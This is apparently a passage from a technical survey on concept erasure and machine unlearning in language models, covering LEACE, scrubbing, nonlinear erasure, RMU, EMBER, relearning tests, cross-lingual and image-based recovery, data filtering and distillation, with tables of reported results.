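When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it, the probes could often still recover them. With the words visible, erasing the parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 percentage points, compared with 17 to 46 points for higher layers. By the data-processing inequality, the information these probes found must have survived the erasure. It could have survived in nonlinear form, since INLP removes only linearly readable information, or in the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text, which Elazar and colleagues left unedited. Later layers may also have recomputed the part of speech from the word's identity.

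The results differed when the words were masked, with probes on later layers reaching only 33% to 42% accuracy after an erasure at layer 2, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. This may be because BERT has no word at a masked position from which to derive the part of speech again, but the erasure could also have damaged the context BERT needed to infer it.

Erasing a concept at different layers can also show where it matters for the final prediction, but the result depends on the erasure method. Elazar and colleagues found that, with visible words, erasing parts of speech had the largest effect at layer 11. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed 20 rounds of INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. With LEACE, the effect was mild before layer 8 and largest at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech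 is concentrated in layer 11. But a small effect in an early layer could also mean that later layers restored the concept, as they did in the probing experiment.

### Concept scrubbing

To prevent this kind of recovery, Belrose and colleagues erased the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Each erasure changes the inputs to all later layers, so they fitted the erasers in order rather than all at once on the intact model. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, applied it, ran the edited vectors through that layer, fitted a new eraser on the result, and continued to the last layer. INLP is unsuitable for this because applying it at several layers makes a model output gibberish.

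They scrubbed parts of speech from three LLaMA and four Pythia models, using about 4.2 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4.2 million to test them. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, a logarithmic form of perplexity, so lower is better. The random control erased a subspace of the same size at every layer. SAL is an older linear method that does not adjust for correlations between the dimensions. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

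| Model | Intact | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

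The random control shows that not every edit of this size does the same damage, and Belrose and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly readable part-of-speech information. But the size of the effect is hard to interpret. SAL achieves the same linear guardedness as LEACE but did more damage in every model, so some of its effect must come from harm to other information. LEACE may also harm other information, to a lesser degree. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing a concept cannot by itself make a model worse than that, so the scrubbing must also have led these models to make confident wrong predictions. A random subspace is also a lenient control, because it probably contains little that the model needs. Erasing an unrelated concept of similar importance would be a stricter test.

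Belrose and colleagues call for testing scrubbing on much narrower concepts and checking that it changes a model's behaviour as expected. If developers applied scrubbing during training, the model might learn to represent the concept nonlinearly instead. They also conjecture that hiding a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable in general. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the concept in encrypted form.

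#### Judging erasure by the model's own predictions

In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the model's own next-word probabilities, instead of an external probe, to measure what remained of a concept after LEACE. One of the concepts they tested was whether a verb should be singular or plural.

Guerner and colleagues first had to deal with correlated features. Suppose a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Even if number were erased perfectly, it could still be recovered from the choice of verb, and removing every trace of it would mean erasing the verb as well. They therefore combined the part erased from one hidden state with the part left in another, so that the verb no longer predicted the number.

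By this measure, LEACE removed 78% of the information about grammatical number in GPT-2 Large and 76% in Llama 2. It removed 57% of the information about grammatical gender in a French GPT-2. The average over all concepts and models was 64%. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining information was nonlinear or LEACE had chosen its directions partly based on correlated features.

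### Erasing nonlinear information

Several newer methods aim for full statistical independence between the hidden state and the concept, which would prevent any classifier from recovering the concept from the hidden state. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents LEOPARD, which keeps a chosen number of dimensions and discards the rest. Training selects the dimensions in which the classes' whole distributions, not just their means, match as closely as possible. The strongest version applies a form of LEACE first.

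In the product example, LEOPARD could keep a and discard b. Whatever the product is, a is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so no classifier can recover the concept from a alone. But this also removes all the information about b from the hidden state.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses a series of small neural networks instead of a projection to erase a concept. Each network reduces HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable similarity function, is zero only if the hidden state and the concept are independent. Some earlier methods mapped hidden states into a larger space of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari and colleagues point out that a classifier can also be nonlinear in that larger space, so these methods stop only one family of classifiers from recovering the concept.

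Simai and colleagues train an autoencoder. An encoder turns the hidden state x into an erased version z, and a decoder tries to reconstruct x from z and the concept label c. The loss is

reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(z, c)

where λ sets how strongly training favours erasure over reconstruction. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, z has to contain only everything else. In the product example, z could be a, and the decoder could recover b by multiplying a by the concept.

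Simai and colleagues prove that if z is independent of the concept and the reconstruction is perfect, z retains as much information about the hidden state as any erased version could. This maximum is the information left in the hidden state once the concept is known. The hidden state in the product example contains two bits, and at most one can survive erasure, so discarding b was not a weakness of projection. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, which is rarely true of attributes such as gender.

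#### Guarantees and costs in practice

None of these methods is guaranteed to reach full independence, because each minimises an estimate from a finite sample. The evidence that they work comes from trying to recover the concept with nonlinear classifiers. The table shows results for erasing gender from BERT's representations of biographies, where always guessing the most common gender would be right about 54% of the time. The LEOPARD and unedited figures come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the others come from a comparison by Simai and colleagues.

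| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

All three methods bring gender accuracy close to guessing, but they differ greatly in how much profession accuracy they lose. The comparison is inexact because Simai and colleagues used deeper probes than is usual in this research, and these might have recovered more from LEOPARD's vectors. The loss also depends on the model that produced the vectors. With profession labels, Obliviator lost little profession accuracy on vectors from DeepSeek 7B, so Akbari and colleagues argue that the trade-off reflects how a model represents gender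 and profession, not necessarily a fixed link between them.

Erasure can make a concept much harder to detect without removing it completely, so near-chance accuracy from a few classifiers does not show that the hidden states are independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues tried other kinds of classifier on tweets from which they had erased a label for the writer's dialect. In one dataset, where guessing would get about 50%, a neural network reached 52.9% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. They also ran a statistical test for any remaining dependence on 20 separate samples. The test found none with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it found dependence in 13 of the 20.

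These experiments erase a concept from one finished vector per text, so no later layer or other position can restore it. Erasing a concept while a model generates text is harder. Simai and colleagues passed the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-7B through their autoencoder at every step and set the concept label to "non-toxic". Newly trained probes still predicted whether the original prompt was toxic with 77.1% accuracy, down from 86.8%. The prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so reducing the probes' accuracy much further would mean erasing the topic too. The generated text was unusable, with a perplexity of 2,807 compared with 3.44 for the intact model. Passing the vectors through the autoencoder without changing the label did similar damage, so the damage came from imperfect reconstruction, not from erasing the concept. A larger autoencoder reduced the perplexity to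 10.9.

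## Claims that a model has unlearned something

Concept erasure edits hidden states while a model runs. Unlearning usually changes the weights instead, so that the model no longer has, or no longer shows, specified knowledge. Developers may want to remove personal data that someone has asked them to delete, copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help a user build a weapon. But "the model has unlearned this fact" can mean any of the following:

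1. The model no longer gives the answer when someone asks in the way the developers tested.
2. No form of question gets the answer out of the model.
3. The weights no longer hold the information.

A precise version of the claim about weights comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

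I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information. If the organization had begun in 1949 and the training text had reflected that, the unlearned weights would be no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

If a model's weights hold nothing about an answer, no question can bring it out more often than guessing would, unless the question itself contains the answer. But a model that fails to give the answer may still hold information about it, and developers usually test only a fixed set of questions. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, applied a common unlearning method to Gemma-2-2B to remove its knowledge of 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. Accuracy on open questions about these concepts fell from 52.3% to 7.3%, but the model still picked the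 right answer from four options 43.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### How unlearning methods change a model

Some unlearning methods don't change the weights. *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, lists several that instead corrupt the input, filter the output or edit activations during a run. The information remains in the weights, so these methods can only support claims about what users can get out of the model. Most other methods train the model further.

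Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the texts the model should forget. Because this can easily ruin the model, a variant called gradient difference also trains on texts whose content the model should keep:

L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

Any change that makes the forbidden text unlikely lowers this combined loss. The model could do this by deleting the fact, or by keeping it and learning to lower the answer's logit.

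Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found evidence of such suppression. They taught a model the personal details of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to part of the data. After one form of gradient ascent, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But it often ranked the correct characters at the very bottom, so its outputs still depended on the right answer and still contained the information. Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97% of the postcodes from the logits.

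Preference-based methods change how the model ranks possible replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour a false answer over the true one more strongly than the original model did. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the true answer without supplying a replacement. Refusal training makes the model more likely to reply "I don't know". In each case, the components that retrieve the true answer may still work but be outweighed by something else, as the option names were outweighed by the descriptions in Laya.

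Representation misdirection (RMU), the method behind the Gemma figures above, trains the model to move its activations at chosen layers towards a random direction when it processes texts on the unwanted topic. For other texts, it keeps the activations close to their original values. Later layers then receive a scrambled vector for the unwanted topic and fail to produce the answer, but weights elsewhere in the model may still hold the facts. Deeb and Roger point out that probes perform poorly on RMU models even though some adversarial prompts can still extract the information.

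### Asking in another language

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested models on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They used translations into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, along with versions of the Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters. After unlearning 10% of the facts in one language, they tested the model in the others.

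TOFU measures whether unlearning succeeded with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a reference model that never trained on the facts to be forgotten. A p-value above 0.1 counts as forgetting, because the test then finds no clear difference between the two models.

Lizzo and Heck first compared seven methods in English on Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23. Only UNLEARN passed the test in any of the models, with p-values of 0.215 to 0.315. Gradient ascent gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁶ and reduced the models' general usefulness to zero. A model that has broken down differs from one that never learned the facts, so it fails the test even if it outputs none of them. Unlike the methods above, UNLEARN trains a small set of weight changes that encode the unwanted facts, removes the part that related tasks also need, and subtracts the rest from the model's weights.

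The table gives UNLEARN's p-values for Llama 3. Each column is the language of the test questions.

| Unlearned in | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unlearned | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Italian | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| Hindi | 0.002 | 0.00004 | 0.0000009 | 0.154 | 0.090 |

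Unlearning in English carried over to Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but not to Hindi in its own script. Unlearning in Hindi did not carry over to any other version. Script had the same effect in Aya 23, where unlearning in English carried over to romanised Hindi and romanised Chinese but not to either language in its native script. Poor translation is an unlikely explanation, since bilingual reviewers accepted 96.5% of the Hindi translations they checked.

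The failures fell below the 0.1 cutoff by very different margins. A p-value of 0.040 is close to passing, while 0.0000009 means the model is still easy to tell apart from one that never learned the facts. Neither p-value measures how many facts survived. The Hindi result is also harder to interpret because unlearning in English did general damage to Llama 3, lowering its usefulness in Hindi by 31%.

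Lizzo and Heck then separated the weight changes that UNLEARN finds into a part shared by all the languages and a remainder for each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing one language's remainder mainly affected that language. The models therefore seem to store these facts partly in a form shared across languages and partly in separate copies for each language. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), their earlier and fuller study, also reports that unlearning in several languages at once improved forgetting in a language they had left out.

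### Showing a picture instead of giving a name

Models that accept images can also be asked for a fact with a picture of the subject instead of its name. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, built a benchmark from facts about 250 real people, landmarks, films and other subjects that the models could recognise both by name and by picture. Each question has one version that names the subject and another that shows it. They made the models unlearn the facts using either text alone or text with pictures, and tested them with pictures that had not been used for unlearning. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the unlearned facts when unlearning could change all of its weights.

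| Method | Unlearned from text, asked by name | Unlearned from text, asked by picture | Unlearned from pictures, asked by picture | Unlearned from pictures, asked by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 74.2% | 52.4% | 66.8% |
| DPO | 58.9% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 68.4% |
| NPO | 49.8% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 62.9% |
| Refusal training | 52.9% | 72.6% | 48.8% | 64.3% |

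NPO on text reduced accuracy by 41% of its original value when the question gave a name, but by only 14% when it showed a picture. Unlearning from pictures transferred better, reducing accuracy by 45% for pictures and 26% for names. This asymmetry appeared with every method, and also when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. In one example, a model that had unlearned Taylor Swift's birthplace from text replied "I do not know" to the written question but "West Reading" when shown a photograph.

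A model presumably retrieves the same stored facts from a name and from a face through partly separate pathways, so unlearning from text could block the pathway from the name and leave the one from the face intact. This does not explain why unlearning from pictures transfers better, and accuracy alone can't show where in the model the change took place.

None of these methods fully succeeded, even on questions in the form used for unlearning. After NPO on text, the model still answered about half of the written questions correctly, and 55.6% of reworded versions. Part of the drop came from a broader loss of accuracy, since accuracy on related subjects that the model was supposed to remember also fell, from 82.3% to 67.4%.

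### Relearning as a test

Since no list of questions can be complete, Deeb and Roger looked for hidden knowledge by training the model instead. They made the model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, so the retraining could not have taught the model the test facts. If the model can answer questions about them anyway, the facts were probably still in the weights, and the retraining undid a suppression that covered the whole set.

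They tried this on Llama 3 8B with gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and a set of hazardous topics from which they had removed overlapping questions. They measured

Recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Because the questions were multiple-choice, guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 80% and guessing gives 25%, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 31%. At a recovery rate of 88%, the unlearned model would score about 70% after retraining, regaining 83% of the original's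 margin over guessing. Retraining brought back much of the model's knowledge of the years even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

The test also worked when Deeb and Roger knew the information was still there. They taught a model the random birthdays of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The first half had not changed, so it must still have held the facts. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%.

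A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not expose the others. How the model learned the facts also matters. When a model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, recovery rates were below 35% after gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. If so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does, may overstate how well unlearning works.

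#### Similar wording and the control that never knew

Relearning could mislead if the new training data revealed the answers or made the model better at answering that kind of question. Ruling this out requires a control model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger trained such a model on some of the random birthdays and tested it on others. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing. They could not run the same control for the twentieth-century events, because every version of Llama 3 was trained on text about them.

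In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied what kind of training data brings unlearned facts back. They made a model unlearn everything about ten of TOFU's invented authors and tested whether it could still name them. One relearning set contained other facts about the same ten authors. The second contained questions asking for the names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

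After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the authors recovered none of the forgotten names, while training on similarly worded questions recovered some after a few updates. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to gradient ascent raising the loss more on stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" than on the names themselves. Training on those phrases with other names made the phrases likely again, and the forgotten names came back with them.

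The control still supports relearning as a test for hidden knowledge. Yoon and colleagues gave both relearning sets to a model trained without the ten authors, and it never produced any of their names. The wording therefore affects how easily the training restores access to the names, but the names must have come from the unlearned model's weights.

They also tried unlearning from many rewordings of each question, which forced the model to suppress the names as well as the stock phrases. After 50 unlearning steps, the similarly worded questions no longer brought back any names. This is an improvement, but it rules out only one way of recovering the names and does not show that the weights no longer hold them.

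### Knowledge left in the token embeddings

Many unlearning methods edit MLPs, partly because causal tracing and related work linked these layers to factual recall. Suslik and colleagues suspected that these edits leave knowledge in the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it processes each token. For example, the embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand" may already share a direction related to Harry Potter.

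Their method, EMBER, looks for such directions by approximating the embedding of each token t as a weighted sum of shared directions zᵢ, with each direction contributing to only a few tokens. It selects the directions that occur mainly in tokens from texts about the concept, and subtracts them:

new embedding of t = old embedding − δ Σ Yᵢₜ zᵢ

The sum runs over the selected directions, Yᵢₜ is the amount of direction i in token t, and δ sets the strength of the edit. The edit changed at most 174 tokens for any concept, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

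Editing only the embeddings lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the 18 concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise to the same embeddings lowered it only to 76.9%, so the size of the drop depends on the direction of the edit.

Suslik and colleagues then combined EMBER with RMU and with CRISP, a method that trains a model to suppress internal features associated with a concept. To test relearning, they trained each model on a few paragraphs about the concept. The table shows accuracy before and after that training.

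| Model and method | MLP method alone: before | MLP method alone: after | With EMBER: before | With EMBER: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 22.2% | 47% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 26.9% | 52% |
| Gemma, RMU | 43.4% | 56% | 29.9% | 47% |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% | 55% | 29.2% | 42% |

Final accuracy was lower with EMBER in every case. On Llama, the amount regained also fell, from 47 to 25 points with RMU and from 39 to 25 with CRISP. Gemma with RMU, however, regained slightly more when EMBER was added (17 points instead of 13) and ended lower only because it had started lower. The best result on Llama came from pairing EMBER with a method that finds similar shared directions in the MLPs and removes them from the weights. That model regained only 6 points and ended at 35%.

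These results show less clearly than Deeb and Roger's experiment how much knowledge remained, because the paragraphs were about the same concept as the test questions and may have taught the model some of the answers. EMBER may also make new learning harder, since every path from the word "Hogwarts" to the output begins at its embedding, and damaging that vector could impede both old and new knowledge of the subject. Comparing the results with those of a model that had never learned about the concept would help separate these effects.

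The edits cover only English tokens, so the same concept may remain accessible in other languages. They also have side effects. A Llama model that had unlearned Valentine's Day fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film, although a Gemma model that had unlearned Harry Potter could still describe Prince Harry.

### Filtering, retraining and distillation

The most direct way to keep information out of a model's weights is never to train on it. Developers can filter the data before training, or retrain an existing model from scratch without the unwanted material. Both require finding that material across the whole dataset, and retraining also means paying for pretraining again.

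*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the relevant tokens within them. With token filtering, the largest model predicted text in the unwanted field only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology, which is close to the filtered field, but did not affect more distant subjects.

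*Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens with data filters of different strengths. The version it reports as most resistant to tampering combined a strong filter with two safeguards added after pretraining. A model trained on filtered data may still infer a missing fact from the remaining data or read it in a user's prompt.

Ordinary unlearning seems to produce a different kind of model than retraining does. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, blended the weights of pairs of models in different proportions. If the blends work about as well as the originals, the two models probably solve the task in similar ways. By this measure, most of the unlearning methods they tested produced models that work differently from retrained ones.

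#### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that two models can behave almost identically while one still holds the unwanted knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two models were nearly indistinguishable. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same result with arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

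A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. Both imitators had matched the reference model's behaviour, so the difference in how fast they learned Korean must have come from information still in the bilingual model's weights.

A developer can first unlearn the knowledge in the ordinary way, then train a fresh model to imitate the result, a process called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that distillation made relearning much slower after each of three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and one that makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The result also depends on how well the first step works. In arithmetic, distillation was less successful after RMU, which had left the model with only 62% accuracy on the skills it should keep, compared with 80% for the uncertainty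 method.

The fresh model can learn about the forgotten material only from the first model's outputs on the distillation texts. If those outputs still vary with the forgotten facts, as the postcode rankings did, they could pass some information to the fresh model. The slow relearning in these experiments suggests that they passed on little.

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from random weights:

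θ(new) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how far the weights move away from the unlearned model. Distillation then repaired the damaged model. A larger α made relearning slower but made the repair take more compute. At its strongest, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

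For a large model, even 60% of the compute for retraining would be far more than ordinary unlearning uses. The evidence is also weaker outside the small test models. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security from Gemma-2-2B, using only 0.015% as much text for the repair as for the original training. Relearning became slower, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and lost ability. Lee and colleagues think more training during the repair would improve the result.
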